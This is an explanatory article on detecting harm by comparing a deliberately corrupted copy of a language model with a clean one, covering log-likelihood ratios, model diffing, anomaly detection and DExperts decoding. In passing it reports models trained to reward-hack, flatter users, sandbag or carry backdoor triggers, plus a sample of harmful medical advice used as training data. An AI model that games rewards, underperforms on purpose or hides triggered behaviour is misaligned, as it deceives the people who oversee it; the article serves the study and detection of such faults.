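# Comparing deliberately corrupted and clean copies of a model as a safety signal

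## What are a corrupted and a clean twin, and what is compared?

Comparing a corrupted and a clean copy of the same model is an AI safety technique used mostly on language models. Someone has trained, prompted or damaged the corrupted twin to make it behave badly, while the tester believes the clean twin behaves well. The tester runs both on the same text and looks for places where their predictions differ, in the hope that these differences show where something dangerous is happening.

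Haseeb and Tahir (2026) built such a pair from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model with public weights, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They kept the original as the clean twin and trained a copy on harmful medical advice. Suppose both models receive a question about frequent nosebleeds after sauna visits, and the answer so far reads "Frequent nosebleeds". The clean twin might give "can" a probability of 0.60 as the next word and "are" 0.20, while the corrupted twin might give them 0.15 and 0.65.

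These probabilities are invented, but the sentence is real. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, print the question among examples of the training data they used at OpenAI. The correct answer begins "Frequent nosebleeds can be concerning". An incorrect one begins "Frequent nosebleeds are usually not a big deal" and then recommends more time in the sauna. The word "are" is harmless in itself, but the two copies give it different probabilities because of how the sentence is likely to continue.

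### From logits to whole answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes one raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. In the nosebleed example, the clean twin's logit for "can" is about 1.1 higher than its logit for "are" (the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.20), while the corrupted twin's logit for "can" is about 1.5 lower than its own logit for "are". The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

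*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the probability of a whole answer as the first token's probability times the second's given the first, and so on. Such products become tiny, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. If p− is the probability the corrupted twin gives a text and p+ is the probability the clean twin gives it, the log-likelihood ratio, D, is log p− minus log p+. D is positive when the corrupted twin gives the text more probability than the clean twin does. For the single word "are" above, D is about 1.2, and for "can" it is about −1.4.

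Long answers have more factors in the product and so tend to come out less probable, whatever they contain. Haseeb and Tahir therefore divide by the number of tokens T:

q(answer) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(token t | question, earlier tokens)

Haseeb and Tahir took 50 questions, each with one good and one bad answer. For each twin, they subtracted the good answer's q from the bad one's, then measured the shift by subtracting the clean twin's result from the corrupted twin's. The shift was positive for all 50 questions and averaged 0.448. Since e to the power 0.448 is about 1.57, the bad answers' typical per-token probability, relative to the good answers', was about 57% higher in the corrupted twin. On ten further questions, the shift averaged 0.290 and was positive for nine. The corrupted twin wrote all the answers in both sets, good and bad, and Haseeb and Tahir warn that this may bias the comparison.

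### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A model computes its logits from two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are stored numbers that are set in training and stay the same whatever the input. Activations are intermediate results that the model computes afresh for each input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, every token position has a running list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds to the numbers in that list. The model computes its logits from the final version of the list.

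Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which shifts its weights. Wang and colleagues let training change all the weights of GPT-4o, typically over 6,000 examples. Haseeb and Tahir used a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds with some scaling factor s:

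W = W₀ + s·BA

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) defines B as a d by r matrix and A as an r by k matrix, where W₀ has d rows and k columns and the rank r is small. That paper and Haseeb and Tahir both use a rank of 32. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, this means learning 131,072 numbers instead of the roughly 4.2 million that full fine-tuning would adjust. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) include adapters of rank 1, where B is a single column and A is a single row. LoRA is also convenient for making twins because removing the adapter restores the clean twin exactly.

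### Ways to make a corrupted twin

The most common way to make a corrupted copy is to fine-tune a model on bad examples, which determine the kind of bad behavior it learns. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) made a toxic copy by training a model on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes copies that learned reward hacking, which means earning a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Each of these copies learned from about 1,000 examples. The same paper's sycophantic copies, which flatter the user, needed only about 20 examples, repeated over ten passes.

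False answers allow a subtler recipe. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, call their corrupted twin an "Evil LLM". Earlier work had trained such a model on ready-made falsehoods, but Guo and colleagues start from correct sentences and mark the tokens that state the fact. Training normally rewards a model for predicting every token of a sentence. In their formula the marked tokens count with a weight α between 0 and 1, and all the others count in full. At α = 0 the copy learns how such a sentence goes and gets no training signal about the fact in it. (Guo and colleagues also describe the marked tokens as having a negative loss, which would push the copy away from the truth. The formula as printed only lowers their weight, at most to zero.)

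A cruder way to corrupt a copy is to train it on mislabelled data. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) does this with image classifiers that may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The researchers take a small set of ordinary images, move every label to the next class in the list, and fine-tune a copy of the classifier on the result. This is meant to wipe out the copy's normal skill while leaving any backdoor in place.

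Adding noise to a model's weights produces a corrupted copy without any training examples. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) does this to models that sandbag, meaning they underperform on purpose, and raises the noise strength from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. The noise damages the copy but does not give it a bad aim.

All of these methods change the model's weights, but a tester can corrupt the input instead. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) runs one model on an image and then again on the same image with random visual noise added. For text, the tester can use a prompt that asks for falsehoods, which Guo and colleagues mention as an alternative to fine-tuning. In these cases, the "twins" are two runs of the same model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*,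 compare several methods of this family, including two that alter the model's internal representation of the image partway through the run and leave both the weights and the input unchanged.

### Known faults and suspected faults

In one set-up, the tester builds the corrupted twin and so knows its fault. The tester also chooses the clean twin. The untouched original is the easiest choice, but a copy fine-tuned on bad medical advice differs from it in two ways, since the copy has seen a lot of medical advice and that advice was bad. The tester can instead use a matched control twin, which is a harmless copy trained on data of the same style, length, topic and format, so that only the harm differs.

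Haseeb and Tahir made a control of roughly this kind by fine-tuning another copy on benign medical advice. Such data is readily available, since the medical dataset common in this research began as pairs of correct and incorrect advice, according to *An Emergent Mirage*. Wang and colleagues generated a correct, an obviously incorrect and a subtly incorrect answer to each of their questions. Liu and colleagues trained their clean twin on non-toxic comments from the same source as the toxic ones, expecting a sharper contrast. They also ran a version with the original model as the clean twin.

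The other set-up starts with a suspect model, which may have a fault that the tester did not put there. The tester compares it with a reference model, often its own earlier version. This is usually called model diffing. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* subtracts a model's logits before a stage of training from its logits afterwards. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a fine-tuned model with its base. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) applies the idea to new model releases, arguing that human-written tests cover only the risks that people have already thought of.

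Both set-ups use the same arithmetic, with the suspect taking the place of the corrupted twin and the reference that of the clean twin. But with a suspect and a reference, the tester doesn't know whether the suspect has a fault or whether the reference shares it. If both models have the fault, subtracting one from the other can cancel what the tester is looking for.

BaDExpert mixes the two. Its defender receives a classifier of unknown origin, without knowing whether it has a trigger or what the trigger is, and makes two copies of it. The defender damages one copy by training it on the mislabelled images and trains the other on correctly labelled images. Training on correct labels tends to weaken a backdoor. The warning sign is also reversed. An input looks suspicious when the damaged copy gives it the same label as the suspect model, because the damaged copy should retain little of the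 suspect model's behaviour except the backdoor.

Experiments on suspect models usually involve a planted fault too, because researchers otherwise couldn't check the results. Researchers call a model with such a fault a model organism. Goodfire, for instance, tested its method on a public model whose developers had trained it to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Whoever grades the experiment knows the fault, but the method has to work without that knowledge.

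### What the tester compares, and what the result decides

Outputs are the most accessible thing to compare. If the tester can see logits, they can compare numbers for each token. If a company offers only finished text, the tester can still collect many pairs of responses and have another language model propose how the twins' responses differ. Barez and colleagues describe this approach for closed models.

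Comparing activations requires access to both models' internals. To study emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after training on narrow bad examples), Wang and colleagues ran the same 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features, many of which people can interpret. Then they ranked all 2.1 million features by how much more active each had become after fine-tuning. Subtracting activations directly like this requires two models with the same internal dimensions.

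Comparing weights requires no prompts, because the tester can subtract one model's matrices from the other's. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* includes a method that does this and keeps only the dominant direction of the difference. For a LoRA copy and its original, the difference is the adapter, s·BA.

Comparisons also differ in purpose. They can be used to choose the next token while a model writes, to judge a single input or answer, or to assess a whole checkpoint, which is a saved state of a model during or after training.

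| Work | The pair | What they compare | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic copy and non-toxic copy | Logits | The next token |
| Chen and colleagues | One model with intact and with corrupted visual input or instruction | Logits | The next token |
| Xie and colleagues | Two copies of a suspect classifier, one fine-tuned on wrong labels and one on right labels | Confidence in the suspect's prediction | Whether to reject one input |
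| Haseeb and Tahir | Copy trained on harmful medical advice and its original | Average log-probability per token | Which of two answers the training favoured |
| Goodfire | One model after and before a stage of training | Logits | Whether a checkpoint has picked up unwanted behaviour |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o after and before fine-tuning | Activations | Whether a whole model has become misaligned |

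### False-positive rate and AUROC

When a comparison serves as a detector, it gives each case a score, and the tester picks a threshold above which a case counts as bad. For example, five harmful answers might score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and five harmless ones 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.2. A threshold of 0.35 catches four of the five harmful answers, a true-positive rate of 80%. It also flags one of the five harmless answers, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.55 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but the detector then catches only three of the harmful answers.

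AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, and it does not depend on the threshold. The ten answers form 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer. The harmful answer scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

The two rates should be read together. Chen and colleagues report that a model asked whether objects were in a picture said yes for 74.4% of those that were there and 8.1% of those that were not. One decoding method changed these rates to 78.3% and 8.9%, and another changed them to 76.0% and 7.0%. The first method has the higher overall accuracy, but part of its gain comes from the model saying yes more often whether or not the object is there.

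When bad cases are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. One of Goodfire's models, trained on data with 5% bad medical advice, gave a harmful answer to an unrelated prompt about once in 10,000 tries. A million answers to such prompts would contain about 100 harmful ones. A hypothetical detector with a true-positive rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 97 of those, along with about 10,000 harmless answers, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged answers would be harmful.

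## Why should the difference between two models say anything about harm?

By itself, the log-likelihood ratio D is evidence about which twin produced a text. A tester who uses it to measure harm has to assume something about how the twins differ.

Because the log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a sum over its tokens, D is too:

D(y|x) = Σₜ [log p−(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log p+(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

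In the nosebleed example, the word "are" contributes about 1.2. Suppose "usually" adds 0.3 and "not" adds 0.6 (these numbers are invented too). The three words total 2.1, so the corrupted twin gives them about eight times the probability that the clean twin does. A token adds nothing if both twins give it the same probability, even if that probability is very low.

### The best test of which twin wrote a text

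Suppose a tester is given an answer from one of the twins and must guess which twin wrote it. The tester can wrongly blame the corrupted twin for the clean twin's answer (a false positive) or miss an answer that the corrupted twin wrote. To limit false positives, the tester chooses an acceptable rate and flags the texts whose D is above the threshold that gives this rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), states that no rule with the same or a lower false-positive rate catches the corrupted twin more often.

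A prompt with only four possible answers is enough to see why it holds.

| Answer | Probability under clean twin | Probability under corrupted twin | Ratio | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 8 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 30% | 35% | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 60% | 15% | 0.25 | −1.39 |

If the tester accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, they can flag answer 1 and catch the corrupted twin 40% of the time, or flag answer 2 and catch it 10% of the time. The two answers are equally rare from the clean twin, so a tester with only the clean twin would have no reason to flag one rather than the other.

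The general proof sets a limit on the false-positive rate. Flagging a text adds its probability under the clean twin to the false-positive rate and its probability under the corrupted twin to the detection rate. The tester should therefore flag the texts with the highest ratio of corrupted to clean probability first, down to the threshold where the false-positive rate reaches its limit. Any other rule with the same false-positive rate must leave out some texts above the threshold and flag some below it instead. The two groups add equally to the false-positive rate, but the group below the threshold adds less to the detection rate.

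The lemma requires two completely specified probability distributions, which statisticians often don't have. Here the tester has both, because the twins are the distributions and the tester can compute p− and p+ for any text. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, add that scoring by the ratio gives the best possible AUROC. These guarantees apply to the sum D, but not to the per-token average that Haseeb and Tahir used, which can rank texts differently. For example, a 100-token answer with D = 10 scores higher than a five-token answer with D = 2 on the sum, but lower on the average (0.1 versus 0.4).

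Longer texts make the twins easier to tell apart. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) applies a standard result to the related problem of telling human text from model text. For a fixed false-positive rate and n independent tokens, the chance of a miss shrinks roughly like

exp(−n · KL(p+‖p−))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it is the average of log p+ − log p− per token over the clean twin's own text. If it is 0.05, the expression is about 0.37 for 20 tokens and about 0.00005 for 200. Real tokens depend on one another, which makes the test harder than this. Still, given long enough answers, a tester could separate two twins that differ only in how often they use bullet points, which is awkward for safety work.

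### From authorship to harm

Even for the question of authorship, D isn't the whole answer. Neyman and Pearson described a test as a rule of behaviour that keeps errors rare in the long run, and they stressed that it doesn't establish whether a hypothesis is true in a particular case. To get a probability for one text, the tester needs Bayes' rule and a prior. If the corrupted twin wrote a share α of all the texts, then

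log odds that the corrupted twin wrote y = D + log(α / (1 − α))

With D = 3, the text is about 20 times as probable under the corrupted twin as under the clean one. If each twin wrote half of the texts, there is a 95% chance that the corrupted twin wrote this one. If the corrupted twin wrote one text in 1,000, the chance is 2%.

In most uses, neither twin wrote the text. A third model or a person did, and the tester wants to know whether it is harmful. Bayes' rule for that question is

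log odds that y is harmful = log [p(y | x, harmful) / p(y | x, harmless)] + log odds of harm for prompt x

To put D in place of the first term on the right, the tester must assume that

p−(y|x) / p+(y|x) = p(y | x, harmful) / p(y | x, harmless)

The comparison assumes that the corrupted twin represents harmful answers in general and the clean twin represents harmless ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma does not support this assumption. The tester also needs the base rate of harm for the prompt, which varies widely between prompts.

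The twins needn't be pure, at least if the tester only wants to rank answers. Suppose 90% of the corrupted twin's answers are harmful and 10% of the clean twin's are, but harmful answers look the same whichever twin writes them, and so do harmless ones. Write r for the true ratio p(y | x, harmful) / p(y | x, harmless). Then

p− / p+ = (0.9r + 0.1) / (0.1r + 0.9)

D rises whenever r rises, so it ranks the answers correctly. But it can't go above 2.20 or below −2.20, so it understates strong evidence. The ranking can also fail if the corrupted twin's harmful answers differ from the clean twin's, or if their harmless answers differ.

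### The harm term and the nuisance term

Let h stand for whether an answer is harmful. The prompt and the answer together settle h, so the chain rule of probability lets either twin's probability for the answer be written as

p(y|x) = p(h|x) · p(y | h, x)

Taking logarithms and subtracting the clean twin's version from the corrupted twin's gives

D(y|x) = log [p−(h|x) / p+(h|x)] + log [p−(y | h, x) / p+(y | h, x)]

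The first part is the harm term, which depends on how often each twin gives harmful answers. The second is the nuisance term, which compares the twins' answers within the harmful group or within the harmless group, so it reflects length, style, topic, format and anything else that distinguishes them. The split is exact. If h is yes or no, the harm term has only two possible values for a given prompt, so every difference in D between two harmful answers to that prompt comes from the nuisance term.

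Suppose 90% of the answers in the corrupted twin's data are harmful and 98% are short, while 10% of those in the clean twin's data are harmful and 2% are short. Also suppose that length and harm are independent within each dataset, and that the twins reproduce these proportions and differ in no other way. The harm term is then log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for a harmful answer and −2.20 for a harmless one. The nuisance term is log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 for a short answer and −3.89 for a long one.

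| Answer | Harm term | Nuisance term | D against the clean twin | D against a matched control twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, short | +2.20 | +3.89 | +6.09 | +2.20 |
| Harmful, long | +2.20 | −3.89 | −1.69 | +2.20 |
| Harmless, short | −2.20 | +3.89 | +1.69 | −2.20 |
| Harmless, long | −2.20 | −3.89 | −6.09 | −2.20 |

With a threshold of zero, the detector flags the harmless short answer and passes the harmful long one. It misjudges harm in both cases, but correctly identifies which twin probably wrote each answer. Harmless short answers make up 9.8% of the corrupted twin's data and only 1.8% of the clean twin's, so such an answer probably came from the corrupted twin.

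A tester who checks the detector only on an equal mix of the twins' own answers would miss this. The AUROC for harm on that mix is 0.99, because the harmful answers in it are mostly short. On new data where half of the harmful answers and half of the harmless ones are short, the AUROC falls to 0.75. If the harmless answers are brief refusals and the harmful ones are long instructions, it is 0.

The last column of the table replaces the clean twin with a matched control twin, whose data is 10% harmful and 98% short. The nuisance term becomes log(0.98/0.98) = 0 for short answers and log(0.02/0.02) = 0 for long ones. Only the harm term is left, so the harmless short answer now scores −2.20 and the harmful long one +2.20.

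The match has to hold separately among harmful and among harmless answers. A control twin can also have 98% short answers overall if all of its harmless answers and 80% of its harmful ones are short. But long harmful answers would then make up 2% of its data and 1.8% of the corrupted twin's, so they would score log(0.018/0.020) = −0.11 and again fall below the threshold.

Zhang and Wischik reach a similar view from work on images. They find the "semantics" of a dataset hard to define rigorously, and propose treating them as whatever features the comparison dataset lacks. If that is right, a tester who builds twins defines "harm" by choosing the two datasets, whether or not they mean to.

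### Reading D as a reward

Reinforcement learning gives the log ratio another interpretation. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward R(x, y) while penalising it for moving too far from the original model π0. For each prompt, they look for the model π that maximises

average of R(x, y) over π's answers − β · KL(π‖π0)

where a larger β means a heavier penalty. To solve this, define

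π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives R = β log(π*/π0) + β log Z(x). Put this in place of R, and the quantity to maximise becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best model. If training gets there, then

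log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x)) = R(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this relation in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train models on human preferences without fitting a separate reward model. If π is the corrupted twin and π0 the clean one, the left side is D. If the reward went to harmful answers, D measures harm, up to a scale factor and a constant that depends on the prompt.

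That constant, log Z(x), cancels when the tester compares two answers to the same prompt. Subtracting one D from the other leaves (R₁ − R₂)/β, so the answer with the higher D has the higher reward.

The log Z term matters a great deal when comparing answers across prompts. Suppose β = 1, and the reward is 2 for a seriously harmful answer, 1 for a mildly harmful one and 0 for a harmless one. On prompt A, the clean twin already gives a seriously harmful answer 90% of the time and a harmless one otherwise. Then Z is 0.9e² + 0.1 = 6.75, and the seriously harmful answer gets D = 2 − log 6.75 = 0.09. On prompt B, the clean twin gives a mildly harmful answer 1% of the time and a harmless one otherwise. Z is now about 1.02, and the mildly harmful answer gets D = 0.98. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the mildly harmful answer and miss the seriously harmful one. D is small on prompt A because the corrupted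 twin can raise the probability of a seriously harmful answer only from 90% to at most 100%.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the best model unchanged. If every possible answer to a prompt is equally harmful, the two models will agree on that prompt and D will be zero for every answer. A tester who wants a single threshold therefore has to estimate log Z(x) for each prompt or find some other baseline.

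The relation can be made to hold for any two models that give every answer some probability, by defining R as β log(π/π0), which makes Z = 1. The existence of such a "reward" therefore does not show what the training encouraged. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to recover a reward from two models, but such methods still need outside evidence of what the reward favours.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well the log ratio works as a reward on new answers. The researchers trained four small language models to prefer agreeing with statements over disagreeing, using four hand-written ways of agreeing and four of disagreeing. The log ratio ranked those answers perfectly, but when the researchers paraphrased them, its accuracy fell to about 2%, below the 50% that guessing would give. Ordinary reward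 models, which compute a score from the language model's internal representation of the answer, stayed at 100%.

Razin and colleagues trace the failure to how a language model divides probability among tokens. Training that makes one token more likely can make its synonyms less likely, because they compete for the same place in the sentence. A corrupted twin could have the same weakness, so a harmful answer could get a low D because its wording is unfamiliar. The effect may be smaller for most corrupted twins, however, because they learn from bad examples alone, whereas the experiment used pairs of preferred and rejected answers for training.

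In the same study, however, when models trained on general chat were tested on mathematics or code, their log ratios ranked answers about as well as the ordinary reward models did, or better. Another experiment tested whether the log ratio could identify a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. It picked out the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, although the model could not generate a single correct route. D might therefore detect a kind of harm that the corrupted twin rarely or never produces.

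### The origin in anomaly detection

Researchers used likelihood ratios to spot unfamiliar data before using them to look for harm. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) traces the approach to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to deep generative models, which learn a probability distribution over images or sequences.

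They wanted to identify bacteria from DNA. A classifier trained on only some bacteria may confidently mislabel an unknown one as one of those, so it needs a way to recognise "out-of-distribution" inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data. The obvious approach, training a generative model on the known bacteria and flagging any sequence to which it gives a low probability, worked poorly, with an AUROC of 0.626. The model's probabilities depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a bacterium is new.

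Ren and colleagues treated each input as a background part, such as the overall mix of letters, and a semantic part, the patterns characteristic of the known bacteria. They assumed that the two parts are independent, so that p(x) = p · p(semantic). Nobody has to identify which letters belong to which part. Instead, the researchers trained a second model on damaged copies of the same data. They picked positions at random, usually 10–20% of them, and replaced each letter there with a different one. This should destroy the meaningful patterns and leave the general statistics largely intact. The score is

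log p(x) under the normal model − log p(x) under the background model

If both models capture the background equally well, the background parts cancel and the semantic parts remain. A low score marks an input as unfamiliar. If we treat the background model as the corrupted twin and the normal model as the clean one, the score is −D.

They also tested the method on images. The table gives the AUROC for the normal model's probability alone and for the best version of the ratio. In the first two rows, that version includes a penalty on large weights in the background model.

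| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Probability alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) | SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.095 | 0.931 |

The gains on the two image tests were large because probability alone did worse than guessing. The model trained on clothing gave the digits a higher probability than the clothes, largely because pictures of digits have more black background. The gain on DNA was smaller. At a threshold with a true-positive rate of 80%, the false-positive rate fell from 66% to 47%, which is still too high for most practical purposes.

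Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer a more general explanation of why the ratio helps. A model's average log-probability on data from some source Q depends partly on how well the model fits Q and partly on Q's entropy, which is roughly how varied and unpredictable the data is. Simple data can therefore score highly under a model of something else. Subtracting a second model's log-probability cancels the entropy. In the notation for twins,

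average D over texts from Q = KL(Q‖p+) − KL(Q‖p−)

This is positive when Q is closer to the corrupted twin than to the clean one. But closeness here depends on every property of the text, including those that make up the nuisance term.

The method also depends on the choice of damage. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the ratio improves on plain probability, on average, only when the background model gives the unfamiliar data a higher log-probability than the familiar data, and nothing guarantees this. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, object that the background model needs tuning and has to capture the background as well as the normal model does. They replaced it with an ordinary file compressor, on the theory that simple images get high probabilities just because they are simple. For CIFAR-10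 against SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 with one type of model. With another type, it lowered the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.589 against TinyImageNet, a set of more varied photographs.

In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) tested how the choice of damage affects the ratio. They trained models on CIFAR-10, used photographs of celebrities as the unfamiliar data, and varied only the brightness of those photographs. With random noise as the damage, the ratio's AUROC rose from 0.010 on the darkest images to 0.870 on the brightest. With Gaussian blur, it fell from 0.941 to 0.004. The faces were equally unfamiliar at every brightness, yet changing the brightness alone was enough to reverse the ranking. Two other kinds of blur also failed at some brightness levels, and the researchers concluded that no single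 perturbation works on all datasets. Their models were variational autoencoders, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that earlier ratio methods work badly on this type of model, so the instability may be milder for the models that Ren and colleagues used.

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) applies the same idea to a pretrained language model and its fine-tuned version. The ratio detects out-of-distribution text without additional training, and it can also be used to choose whether the general or the specialised model should answer a question. This is a reason for caution when looking for harm, because comparing a copy fine-tuned on bad medical advice with its original may mainly detect medical text.

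## Can a bad copy keep a model safe while it writes?

Besides scoring finished text, a program can compute the log-likelihood ratio for every candidate token while a model writes, and use it to make some tokens less likely. Liu and colleagues did this in DExperts, their 2021 method for stopping GPT-2 from producing toxic text. It worked well in their tests, but later experiments with related methods suggest that some of the gains from this approach have little to do with the bad copy.

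### One step of DExperts

DExperts runs three models side by side. The main model produces the text that the user will read. A corrupted twin has learned from toxic online comments, and a clean twin has learned from non-toxic ones. (Liu and colleagues call the twins the anti-expert and the expert.) All three process the same text so far and compute logits: z for the main model, z− for the corrupted twin and z+ for the clean twin. The program then draws the next token from

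softmax(z + α(z+ − z−))

where α sets the strength of the correction.

The paper illustrates this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Neither "her" nor "his" is a toxic word, but "her" is more likely to lead to violence. With invented logits for three candidate words and α = 1, the step looks like this:

| Next word | z | z+ | z− | z + (z+ − z−) | Probability before | Probability after |
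|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 57% | 7% |
| his | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 35% | 86% |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 7% |

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the rule can also be written with D:

new probability ∝ p(token) · exp(−α · D(token))

The corrupted twin gives "her" a probability of 84% and the clean twin gives it 24%, so D is 1.24 and the rule divides the main model's probability by about 3.4. For "his", D is −1.76, so the rule multiplies the probability by about 5.8. The last column shows the results rescaled to add up to one.

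Because of this rescaling, D has no effect when it is the same for every candidate word. DExperts can favour the better of the available words, but it changes nothing when they are all equally bad. It also never revises a word it has already written.

### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as the main model, set α to 2 and tested 10,000 non-toxic prompts. For each prompt they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, and lower values suggest more fluent text.

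| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Clean twin alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large with only the corrupted twin | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| GPT-2 Large with both twins | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The version with only the corrupted twin uses the main model in place of the clean one, so its logits are (1 + α)z − αz−. It removed far more toxicity than the version with only the clean twin, even though the clean twin was trained on 1.4 million comments and the corrupted twin on 160,000.

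Subtracting the toxic copy alone also produced the least fluent text. GPT-2 learned from web pages, so a copy trained on toxic comments is both more toxic and more like an online comment in style. Subtracting that copy pushes the text away from both traits. A clean twin trained on comments from the same source cancels most of the difference in style, which probably explains why adding it lowered perplexity from 52.0 to 32.4.

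A second experiment, on positive and negative sentiment, shows the same problem more plainly. The twins had learned from film reviews, and GPT-2 on its own always continued the prompts negatively. The positive twin alone continued them positively 43.8% of the time, but it tended to turn every subject into films and had a perplexity of 64.3. Using both twins to steer GPT-2 gave positive continuations 36.4% of the time, with a perplexity of 45.8. Subtracting only the negative twin gave 4.4%, which shows that a bad copy can push a model away from one kind of text without making the opposite kind much more likely.

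Human raters found a smaller benefit than the classifier measured. They compared random continuations of 120 prompts and judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. A random continuation of a harmless prompt usually has little toxicity to remove, whereas the automatic measure uses the most toxic of 25 continuations. Liu and colleagues point out that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups, so a method can improve its score by avoiding those mentions.

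Running three models instead of one slows generation. A 20-token continuation took 0.094 seconds with GPT-2 alone, 0.186 with a small clean and corrupted pair added, and 0.334 with a large pair. Training needed only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes on one graphics processor to match the best competing method in the study. The pair can also steer a model whose weights aren't public. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 Ada returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but applying the correction to those tokens cut average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

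### What has replaced it

Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, also use a toxic copy, but they penalise a token only if the toxic copy gives it a higher probability than the main model does. They multiply the token's probability by exp(100 · (p − p−)), where p is its probability under the main model and p− is its probability under the toxic copy. A token with 5% under the main model and 7% under the toxic copy therefore keeps 14% of its original probability.

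Park and Rudzicz tested this on 1,225 prompts that had drawn toxic text from every model in an earlier study. Using the toxic copy reduced the share of toxic continuations from 38.9% to 29.5%. Training GPT-2 on unusually clean web pages reduced it to 11.2%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 5.75%. In DExperts, however, the toxic copy helped more than the clean one, so neither is always more useful. Park and Rudzicz also used Perspective API both to select their training pages and to score the results, which may make all of these results look better than they are.

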